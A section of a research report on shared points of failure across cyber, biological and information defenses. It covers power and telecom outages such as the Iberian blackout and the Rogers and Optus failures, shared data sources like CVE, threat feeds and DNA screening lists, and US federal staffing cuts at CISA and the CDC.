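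To learn whether patching in a hurry causes outages in general, researchers could compare organizations that patched PHP within a few days with similar ones that took several weeks. KSL reports that PHP patching led to some other limited outages and delays, so there should be more cases to study. If 3% of the fast group and 1% of the slow group had a serious outage that month, and the groups were otherwise alike, haste would account for about two thirds of the fast group's outages. The groups may differ, though, since organizations that patch fastest often have the most complicated systems. Each organization's outage record in quieter months would be a useful check.

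If the volume of patches drives outages, outages should be more common after large batches. October's batch was larger than November's, and Krishnan's finding implies that no comparable run of outages followed it. This is some evidence against the theory, but one month proves little, and the PHP warning came only after October's batch. More data will come soon, because on 17 November US authorities urged organizations to install a fix for Java, another widely used programming language, after a security company used AI to help find a flaw in it.

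## Which defenses stop when electric power or telecommunications fail?

Almost every defense described so far depends on electric power and telecommunications, including those that use no AI. Hospitals, data centers and telephone companies keep batteries or generators, so an hour-long power cut does little harm. Defenses start to fail when an outage outlasts these backups, which usually run out first at mobile masts.

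### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of continental Spain and Portugal shut down. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarizes the official investigation by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. They called the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Investigators found that the blackout had many interacting causes. Alternating current carries reactive power, which pushes voltage up unless something absorbs it. Spain's solar and wind plants did not absorb more of it when the voltage rose, and some conventional plants did not follow the rules on absorbing it. Spain also had equipment designed to absorb reactive power, but staff connected it by hand, and at 12:32 only 58% of its capacity was in use.

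ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the last half minute before the collapse. Plants producing 355 MW disconnected at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Each loss left the grid less able to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. This was a cascade, but many of the plants also shared a weakness because their protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard remedy when demand exceeds supply, but this could not stop the collapse because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further.

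The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that it had all its substations live by 4 a.m. and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

Portugal's mobile masts have batteries that last two to eight hours, and operators support the most critical masts with generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. A Spanish mast with eight hours of battery would have run out of power at about 8:30 p.m., more than seven hours before the last substations came back. Traffic surged, and GSMA, the mobile industry's association, reports that Portuguese operators took drastic steps to save power. Some operators kept far more customers connected than others, which helped because a phone can use any network for an emergency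 call. Portugal's regulator found that access to 112, the emergency number, was severely restricted on fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network survived, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

The blackout disrupted ambulance services more than hospital equipment. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, found that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout. Some digital radio stations lost power, and many staff did not know how to use analog radios. Most gas stations could not pump fuel. Generators kept diagnostic equipment and medical records available in many hospitals, but many primary care clinics lost access to patients' records. At least one person died when a home ventilator failed.

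Some emergency call centers received up to five times their usual number of calls, but Asturias, in northern Spain, recorded slightly fewer than usual. Castro-Delgado and colleagues suspect that people there could not get through, so a drop in calls may be a sign of a communications failure.

During the 2025 Iberian blackout, the authorities sent no mass text alerts, and patchy coverage would have kept many people from receiving them. Battery-powered radios filled part of the gap. WorldDAB's *Radio, key to the 2025 blackout* (2025) emphasizes their role, although WorldDAB promotes digital radio and so has an interest in doing so. False explanations also spread. Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* repeated a claim that extreme atmospheric conditions had contributed. The claim came from a message attributed to Portugal's grid operator, which denied issuing it. The official investigation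 does not list weather among the causes.

Many people suspected that a cyberattack had caused the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled one out the next day, but the Spanish government still assigned one of the two working groups in its inquiry to cybersecurity. A blackout can therefore give cyber defenders urgent work while weakening their own connections.

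### An hour, a day and a week without power

Published backup times vary a great deal, and some are rules or proposals, which do not guarantee that the equipment will last that long.

| Site | Backup time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile mast | 2 to 8 hours | Batteries in Portugal (INESC TEC) |
| Ultra-cold laboratory freezer | A few hours | Typical time to warm from −80 °C to −50 °C with the door shut |
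| Data center | At least 12 hours | Fuel on site, under the Uptime Institute's standard |
| Telephone exchange for emergency calls | 24 hours, or 72 if it routes calls for a wider area | US rule, which allows alternatives |
| Hospital | 72 hours | Proposal in Portugal |

A Portuguese parliamentary group made the proposal for hospitals and would also require 24 hours for most other critical infrastructure, according to Euronews' *'It felt like the world was ending'* (2026). US accreditation rules call for hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help but do not require 96 hours of fuel.

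What follows for each family of defense is partly inference, since nobody seems to have timed them side by side.

Cyber defenses lose little in the first hour. Data centers switch to generators, and attackers cannot reach computers that are off. After a few hours, analysts working from home lose their connections, but the servers they protect keep running and attackers elsewhere can still reach them. After a day, the servers depend on fuel deliveries. After a week, either a team outside the region has taken over or many of the servers are off.

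Biological defenses weaken more slowly, but the damage lasts longer. When a DNA company loses power, it stops making DNA as well as screening orders, so the loss of screening does no harm. Outbreak surveillance can tolerate missing an hour of reports. After a day, clinics have fallen behind on reporting cases, and laboratories without generators may have lost frozen samples and reagents that they cannot quickly replace. After a week, many vaccines are too warm to use, and any outbreak has kept spreading.

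Information defenses are needed first, because people want an explanation within minutes. In the first hour most phones still work, so both rumors and corrections spread. As mobile masts fail, officials need radio to reach the public. After a week they may depend on printed notices and word of mouth. In Puerto Rico, about nine in ten mobile masts were still out of service a week after Hurricane Maria in 2017, though the storm had also damaged many of them directly.

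### Networks that need each other to restart

In February 2021 extreme cold struck Texas and neighboring states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reports that the main Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half its record winter demand, for more than two days. Operators across the region cut off 23,418 MW of demand, 20,000 MW of it in Texas, to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

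The February 2021 cold was a common cause of failure, since it froze equipment at both power plants and gas wells. The two industries' dependence on each other then made the shortage worse. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) explains that the region's power plants rely heavily on gas, while gas companies need electricity to produce, process and transport it. Some of the emergency power cuts hit gas facilities that nobody had listed as critical, which left power plants with even less fuel.

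A simple model shows how much such a loop can add. Suppose that each 1,000 MW of demand that operators cut off also stops the gas supply for 200 MW of power plants. The operators must then cut another 200 MW, which costs 40 MW more, and so on:

1,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1,250 MW

If each cut reduced generation by half as much as it reduced demand, the cuts would total 2,000 MW. If the two reductions were equal, cutting demand would not help. The fraction of one half is only an illustration, and it can fall close to zero if utilities know which customers supply gas and leave them connected. Texas passed a law in 2021 to identify these facilities.

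Power and telecommunications also depend on each other. Masts need electricity, and engineers restarting a grid need to talk to power stations and substations. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that, after the Iberian blackout, the head of the expert panel recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours, which is at least three times as long as the Portuguese masts' batteries last.

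### Emergency calls when the network itself fails

Telephone networks can also fail while the power stays on. The Canadian operator Rogers lost its core network on 8 July 2022, and more than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that mobile and fixed-line services shared this core. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter, and a flood of routing data crashed the core routers. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage* reports the review's finding that configuring those routers differently would have prevented the failure.

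The engineers' tools and phones also ran on the core network, so Rogers had to send them SIM cards from other operators to let them talk to each other. It took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

Many 911 calls failed during the Rogers outage even though other Canadian networks were working. The Rogers masts still had power and kept transmitting, so phones stayed attached to them instead of looking for another network. *Internal CRTC files show poor probe of Rogers outage* (Malone, 2023), an opinion article, criticizes the regulator's investigation and mentions one death during the outage.

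Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had a similar failure on 18 September 2025. It affected three states and territories and part of a fourth for almost 14 hours, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). About 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, and the outage has been linked to multiple deaths. An independent review commissioned by Optus found at least ten mistakes in a routine firewall upgrade, according to RNZ (2025). Optus gave its contractor Nokia the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, so the network looked healthier than it was.

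TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, notes that the review did not settle why so many phones failed to switch to another operator. The same question had come up after an Optus outage in November 2023. A government review of that outage made 18 recommendations, including that masts should stop transmitting when they lose contact with their core network. The government accepted all 18, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure. The rule about masts might not have helped in 2025, because ordinary calls still worked.

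Routine changes triggered both failures, as well as the US air-traffic failure of November 2026. Rival networks are useful backups only if phones can tell that their own network has failed, which is the same problem as the faulty switch between two AI providers. Rival networks may also share equipment. In May 2025 an update by Telefónica reportedly cut off 112 in some Spanish regions, and customers of all the major operators reported problems, according to ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*.

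### AI data centers and the grid

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that utilities increasingly use AI to manage the grid, while AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If operators ever needed AI to restart the grid, they would face a loop like the one in Texas. They do not seem to need it yet, but Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some of the people who could step in.

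Data centers can also disturb the grid directly. A January 2025 NERC review describes how, in July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage. Equipment at about 60 data centers switched to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, its voltage rose, and operators had to bring it down. Staff then had to reconnect many of the data centers by hand. The coupling factor was the protective equipment, much of which switched over after counting three dips within a minute. No blackout followed, but the lost demand equaled about three quarters of the generation that Spain lost in the 20 seconds before its grid collapsed, and voltage rose in both cases.

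Strain on the grid will probably grow. NERC's 2025 long-term assessment forecast that peak summer demand in North America would rise by about 224 GW over ten years, largely because of data centers. The real increase may be smaller, since developers often apply for grid connections in several places and build in only one.

Regulators also have to decide who loses power first. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers above 75 MW, to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. This protects homes and hospitals, but it could cut off computing power that cyber defenders are using, perhaps during the same emergency.

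### How much generators, satellite links and paper help

Generators remove most of the risk for the first day. Once their tanks are empty, a hospital, an emergency call center and a data center may all need the same fuel company, and all three lose power if it cannot deliver. Larger tanks and separate fuel contracts would help, but more generators would not. According to Lusa (2026), the Portuguese parliamentary group recommended agreed procedures for refueling generators at critical sites and an alert system that does not rely on commercial networks.

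Satellite links bypass damaged masts and cables, and Japan has used them widely as an emergency backup, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Their terminals still need power, and many users may depend on one company. A software failure interrupted Starlink's service worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, and a cyberattack disabled thousands of Viasat modems in 2022. If a hospital and a police force both rely on Starlink during a blackout, a fault at Starlink could disconnect both.

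Paper is the most independent of the three because it needs no electricity and no supplier during the emergency. Ambulance crews can record patients on it, and a hospital can keep a list, printed beforehand, of people who use ventilators at home. But people cannot search millions of log entries for an intruder or compare a DNA order with a database of dangerous sequences by hand. Castro-Delgado and colleagues recommend combining paper procedures, satellite phones and analog radios, and holding regular drills. The drills matter most for the radios, which some Spanish ambulance services already owned in April 2025 but rarely used.

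## Which defenses draw on the same data and warning feeds?

Even with power, a network and working software, a defense needs data on what to look for. Security teams use lists of software flaws and attackers' addresses, laboratories use archives of virus sequences, and people who correct rumors use whatever data the platforms let them see.

A shared source can disappear because its funding ends or its owner closes it. Users usually notice this quickly, as they would an outage, and a recent copy of the data protects them for a while. A shared source can also carry an error that every user accepts. If a town's only flood gauge reads half a meter too low, the fire service, the water company and the local radio station will all announce that the river is safe, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Copies of the data do not help because they contain the same wrong reading.

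### The list of software flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known software flaws, each with a shared identification number. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the list under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An authorized organization, often the software's maker, assigns each number and publishes a short record of the flaw. NIST, the US standards institute, adds the record to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts have traditionally supplied a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products. Many scanners compare the software on a company's computers with such product lists and use the scores to rank which flaws staff should fix first.

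Tools that copy data from a shared source also copy its errors. In August 2023 the NVD gave a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to an old bug in curl, a data-transfer program used on a huge number of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that the bug was not a security problem, since at worst it made curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying. The NVD later cut the score to 3.3, but until then any tool that copied it reported the bug as critical. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 says in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) that many businesses still treat this data as "one reliable source of truth", which he thinks has been unsafe for some time.

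The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its federal contract would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran for 11 months, The Record (2025) reports. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated it, and that the money now seems to come from a protected line in CISA's budget. During a stoppage, scanners would still have recognized old flaws, but the damage would have grown with each new flaw that had no common number. IT Pro put the number of CVEs for 2026 at more than 67,000 in mid-September, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put it above 100,000 two months later. At that rate, about 540 a day,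 a one-week stoppage in the autumn would have left nearly 3,800 flaws unnumbered.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is still running, but its coverage is shrinking. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add details only to flaws that meet certain criteria. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and it set aside most of a backlog that dates from early 2024. Staff had processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. At that pace, they would have processed fewer than half of the flaws published in 2026.

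Flaws outside NIST's criteria stay in the NVD, but if nobody supplies a list of affected products, a scanner that relies on the NVD has nothing to match and can't distinguish a computer with the flaw from a safe one. One of the criteria, according to The Hacker News (2026), is that the flaw appears in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so an exploited flaw that CISA has missed may get less attention from NIST too.

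Large suppliers are less exposed. The scanner maker Tenable claims it does not depend on the NVD for scores or for developing its checks. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes CISA's published plan to improve the records at their source, but the plan sets no deadlines.

Europe now has alternatives to the American CVE list. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. Some accounts, including one by daily.dev (2026), present it as a response to the funding scare, although an EU directive had required it since 2022. Much of its content comes from CVE records, so it would help more if the CVE list disappeared than if the list contained errors. CIRCL, a response center in Luxembourg, runs a separate scheme that lets organizations number flaws without asking a central body. The EU's Cyber Resilience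 Act may eventually provide a more independent source, because it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws to European authorities from September 2026.

### Threat-intelligence feeds

Threat-intelligence feeds list signs of attackers, such as the internet addresses they use, the domains they register and the digital fingerprints of their malware. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared the paid feeds of two leading vendors. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries for those groups appeared in both feeds. When an entry appeared in both, the slower vendor was about a month behind. The overlap figures generously treat each entry as valid for 360 days, so the true overlap may be even lower.

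Low overlap suggests that each vendor sees a small part of the threat. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. In a broader comparison, 13% of the first vendor's entries also appeared in the second vendor's feed, while 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. If each vendor is equally likely to notice any malicious address or file, whether or not the other has noticed it, then the second vendor sees about 13% of everything and the first about 1.3%. Together they see

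1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.013) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The assumption is doubtful. The 14% estimate is too low if the vendors overlap less than chance predicts because they have different kinds of customers, and too high if they overlap more because they share sensors or copy from each other. Either way, the two feeds overlap so little that a customer who loses one loses nearly everything it contained.

Free feeds, by contrast, can overlap heavily. Bouwman and colleagues also compared four of them and found that 78% of the addresses on AlienVault were also on CINS Score, and 83% of those on CINS Score were also on AlienVault. They chose feeds that others often reuse, so this overlap is not typical, but it shows that a second feed can add little to the first.

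The upstream source is often VirusTotal, a Google service that collects verdicts from many security companies. *MANTIS* (2025), a study of malicious domains, counts more than 90 scanners behind its web-address feed. More than 4,000 volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in 2020 to pool new information. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly aggregated existing industry sources, and that its automatic VirusTotal check kept many volunteers' submissions off the final list. The check kept false alarms low but excluded much of what only the volunteers knew. Existing services already covered 58.4% of the domains on the list, but only 25.1% of those that concerned COVID-19.

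*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined the free rules that many tools use to recognize malware. Most reuse is done by copying files, and the copies do not change when the original author fixes a rule. One collection of more than 2.4 million rules lagged behind the originals by an average of 3,021 days, or over eight years.

*BotScan* (2026) shows both kinds of failure. It probed the internet directly and found 382 addresses of servers that control hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, then looked them up in three well-known services.

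| Service | Malicious | Benign | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 300 | 6 | 76 |
| URLhaus | 267 | 0 | 115 |
| IBM X-Force | 80 | 302 | 0 |

An analyst who finds no record is left uncertain, but one who sees a verdict of "benign" may stop investigating. These figures depend on BotScan's findings being correct, so some of the disagreements could be BotScan's mistakes.

Which feeds a defender buys may matter more than how many. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, checked ten kinds of public source against 54 attacks on infrastructure. Reports by leading security vendors covered 42 of the attacks, and no other kind of source covered more than 15. Adding one more kind raised the total to 50. These numbers overstate how well the sources warn of attacks, because the study included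 only attacks that had left some public sign by the day they happened, and it also counted reports published afterward. The National Vulnerability Database had entries for 11 of the 12 comparison cases, in which a serious weakness was not followed by a publicly reported attack. An entry there is therefore a poor warning of an attack, though the database is a good list of what to patch.

### Virus sequences and lists of dangerous DNA

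Laboratories that track outbreaks compare the genetic sequences of viruses from many countries. GISAID, which opened in 2008, is the main archive of sequences from influenza viruses and the virus that causes COVID-19. Its users must register, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and agree not to share it with others. These terms encourage sharing by countries that fear others will publish or profit from their data first. They also prevent anyone else from offering a public copy, so access depends on one organization.

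In March 2023 a group of scientists found sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan on GISAID. Chinese researchers had uploaded the sequences, which soon disappeared from view. After the group published an analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended the accounts of several scientists in the group, saying they had broken its terms, which they denied. In 2024 other researchers started Pathoplexus, an alternative that lets contributors restrict the use of their data for a limited time.

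GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan exchange new sequences daily and let anyone download them, so the loss of one center would do limited harm. But the exchange also copies errors from one database to the others. Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) found more than two million GenBank entries with contamination, meaning that DNA from one organism appears under the name of another.

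Errors in shared genetic databases can affect DNA order screening as well as outbreak tracking. US guidance from 2010 advised companies to compare each order with GenBank and flag it if the closest match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on a government list. If GenBank listed a dangerous sequence under a harmless organism's name, every company using this method could approve an order for it.

The lists also have gaps. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many DNA companies follow a common voluntary protocol, and that comparing orders with known sequences becomes less reliable once AI can redesign a protein so that it no longer resembles the original but may still work. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Science* with four screening tools from different companies. Many redesigned toxins got through because the tools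 all looked for resemblance. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to remain dangerous.

The US is moving toward a single list of dangerous sequences. Under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm that identifies the sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that use a NIST-verified screener, a requirement that takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will also test the screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This should raise the standard at the weakest companies, which are the ones an attacker would choose, but anything NIST leaves out could pass everywhere at once. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening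 at an inflection point*, expects US requirements to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market, and NIST's omissions could spread with them. Companies can reduce this risk by adding their own sequences to the official list.

### Platform data and fact-checks

Researchers who study false stories need to see how posts spread, and only the platforms hold complete records. Access has narrowed since 2023, when Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many newsrooms used to follow stories on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open to academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most news organizations.

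European law, by contrast, has since October 2025 let researchers approved by national regulators request internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such rules protect against a platform closing its tools, but researchers still depend on the platform to supply complete and accurate data, and outsiders can rarely check that it has.

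Corrections also come from a small group. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted about 440 active fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025, and Meta's payments supported many of them. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in April 2025 but kept it elsewhere at the time. In June 2025 Google said its search results would no longer highlight fact-checks that publishers had tagged with ClaimReview, a labeling standard that lets software find them.

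A single mistaken fact-check can spread as widely as a wrong severity score. In November 2021, Lead Stories, a fact-checker working with Meta, marked a *BMJ* investigation into a vaccine trial as missing context, and Facebook warned users who shared the article. The journal called the check inaccurate, but Lead Stories stood by it.

In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and the platform shows those that people with differing views rate as helpful. X uses a similar system. These systems let many more people write corrections, but some of those people rely on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that notes on X cited fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier work had reported. If fact-checkers closed, some notes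 would lose their evidence too.

### Sources that serve more than one family

Defenses within each family (cyber, biological and information) rely heavily on shared data, but few defenses in different families use the same sources. The CVE list does not help outbreak surveillance, for example, and GISAID does not help correct false claims. This makes it less likely that the failure of one data source would weaken several families at once. Three partial exceptions stand out.

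Social media is the most important source these defenses share. Information defenders study it directly, and health agencies use it, along with news reports, to notice unusual illnesses early. Cyber defenders use it too. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that reads security posts on several platforms, and reports that each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. If a large platform restricted access to its data, all three kinds of defense could lose some early warning. A coordinated campaign of fake posts could mislead all three, though health agencies and security teams normally confirm such signals elsewhere before acting.

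Security teams use MISP, a free program whose development CIRCL leads, to share signs of cyberattacks, and some analysts also use it to record disinformation campaigns. In 2020 its developers set up a server for sharing medical information, cyber threats and disinformation related to COVID-19. Organizations run their own copies, so one server's failure stays local, but a flaw in the program could affect them all.

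The last exception is NIST, which will maintain both the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and the list of dangerous DNA. The two use different data, so an error in one should not reach the other. A funding shortage is more likely to affect both, since NTI notes that NIST's new screening duties are "subject to the availability of funding" and NIST already cannot keep up with its work on the NVD.

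## Do budget cuts, political shocks and staff shortages weaken several defenses at once?

A government can shrink several agencies with one decision, even when they share no software, data or buildings. The main example is the United States since January 2025. Its federal agencies employ many of the people who watch for cyberattacks, outbreaks and foreign propaganda, and a few White House orders reached nearly all of them.

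### One employer for many defenses

President Trump froze most federal hiring on his first day back in office. His administration then offered employees paid leave if they agreed to resign or retire by the end of September 2025, according to *Agency Workforce Changes* by GAO, Congress's auditor. In February 2025 Trump told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. In November the head of the federal personnel office said that about 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined, according to California Insider's *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015*.

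The table shows what happened to the agencies that matter most here. The headcounts for CISA, the cyber agency, and for a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office that worked on biological threats are official figures from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The headcount for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, is an official figure reported by Partnership to End Addiction. The entries on foreign influence come from officials' announcements and news reports of the time.

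| Organization | Staff in 2024 | Latest official count | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 3,395 | 2,285 in March 2026 (−33%) | About $2.9 billion in 2025; the White House requested $2.5 billion for 2027 |
| CDC | 12,820 | 10,054 at the start of 2026 (−22%) | Congress still funds many programs that have few staff |
| DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction | 223 | 137 in March 2026 (−39%) | Congress split its programs among other offices in April 2026 |
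| State Department's Global Engagement Center | About 120 | None; its successor closed in April 2025 | Over $50 million a year, now nothing |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Not public | Disbanded in February 2025 | Not public |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Not public | Cut back from August 2025 | Not public |

The CDC may have lost more people than the official count suggests. CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* cites a union-backed estimate that about 8,895 people were working there in May 2026, 30% fewer than in March 2025. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* puts the loss at 26.7% over a different period, September 2024 to February 2026. Some CDC employees are also on paid leave while courts consider their layoffs, so the payroll includes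 people who aren't working.

Official staff counts can also lag behind departures. The official count for CISA was 3,178 employees at the end of September 2025, but the agency's shutdown plan listed 2,540 in May. People who had accepted the resignation offer probably stayed in the official figures until their paid leave ended.

DHS as a whole had about as many civilian employees in March 2026 (227,800) as in September 2024 (227,600), because Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by almost half. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that some CISA staff moved to immigration enforcement. The change in the department's priorities affected CISA much as a budget cut would have.

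Congress protected budgets better than staffing at CISA and the CDC. The White House asked to cut CISA's 2026 budget by $490 million, and ASIS International, a security industry association, reports that Congress agreed to cut between $130 million and $300 million, or 4 to 10%. CISA still lost about a third of its staff. According to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026), the CDC workers' union counts roughly 50 programs that Congress has fully funded but that have little staff. Tracking only budgets would miss these shortages.

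Staff losses were uneven across the CDC. The centers for respiratory diseases and for emerging diseases such as Ebola each lost about 17% of their staff, according to New York Times figures cited in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say*. That is well below the agency's average. But only one of the 11 people who ran CDC centers in March 2025 was still there, and acting directors ran most of the other centers.

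### Why the losses last

Replacing a lost team of experts can take a year or more, far longer than the hours AWS needed to restore its database. In June 2026 the secretary of homeland security said that CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearances.

The offices that do the hiring also lost people. The CDC workers' union says the agency has lost 98% of its human resources staff (Mother Jones, *Union*, 2026). The federal personnel office, which serves every agency, lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026 (GAO, 2026). By the union's count, the CDC hired 95 people from January to July 2026, about one for every six it had laid off. In October, CDC leaders said a new hiring plan was nearly finished, but employees had heard similar messages since March (Heckman,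 *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*, 2026).

Common-cause failures happen close together, whereas the losses at CISA and the CDC came in waves over more than a year. Losses many months apart can still overlap because these agencies recover slowly, just as two pumps are out of service together if the second breaks before anyone has repaired the first.

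CISA's staffing is now recovering. The White House announced on 25 November 2026 that the agency had added more than 200 people, expected to add over 400 more, and was exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If all of these hires came after March 2026, when CISA had 2,285 employees, and nobody else left, it would have almost 2,900, close to the 2,865 positions in the White House's 2027 budget request. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* describes this request as a reduction of 867 positions, which is correct relative to the posts that Congress had funded, but it is an increase over the number of people who worked there in March. With 2,865 or 2,900 employees, CISA would be about 15% smaller than in 2024.

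### Four offices against foreign influence

In 2024, at least four parts of the US government did overlapping work against foreign influence campaigns. The State Department's Global Engagement Center exposed propaganda abroad, and an FBI task force investigated it at home. An intelligence center pooled what the spy agencies knew, and CISA helped election officials answer false claims about voting.

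Four US federal bodies that countered foreign influence or election misinformation lost most of that work within about nine months. Congress let the legal authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA halted its work on election misinformation. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other units would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers whose jobs included keeping elections secure.

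These offices were redundant, since each could have noticed a campaign that the others missed. But they were all vulnerable to the same political shock, because one administration controlled them and objected to the work itself. Intelligence agencies, technology companies and university researchers still look for foreign campaigns, but there are no public figures on how many now go unnoticed.

The plan Gabbard announced to shrink her office by more than 40% cut back its work against propaganda and two other centers, one for intelligence on cyber threats and one for biosecurity and weapons proliferation. It is probably the clearest case of a single decision reducing cyber, biological and information defenses at once.

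### Shutdowns and the information-sharing law

When Congress does not pass a budget in time, US agencies must send home most employees whose work does not protect life or property. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. The CDC planned to furlough 8,742 people, according to Roll Call's *Layoffs to hit beleaguered CDC if there's a shutdown* (2025), and CISA planned to keep only 889 of its 2,540 employees, which would leave each agency with roughly a third of its staff. On 10 October the CDC also laid off about 1,300 people, then reinstated about half of them by the following Monday (Roll Call, 2025).

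The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired as the shutdown began. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of cyberattacks with each other or the government. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, mostly in temporary funding bills, so every budget dispute can suspend it again. It lapsed a second time in early 2026, and the current extension runs to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

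The lapses may have done little direct harm. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. Industry groups are more worried about Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and patch flaws quickly. They wrote that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections, but they were lobbying for the extension, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

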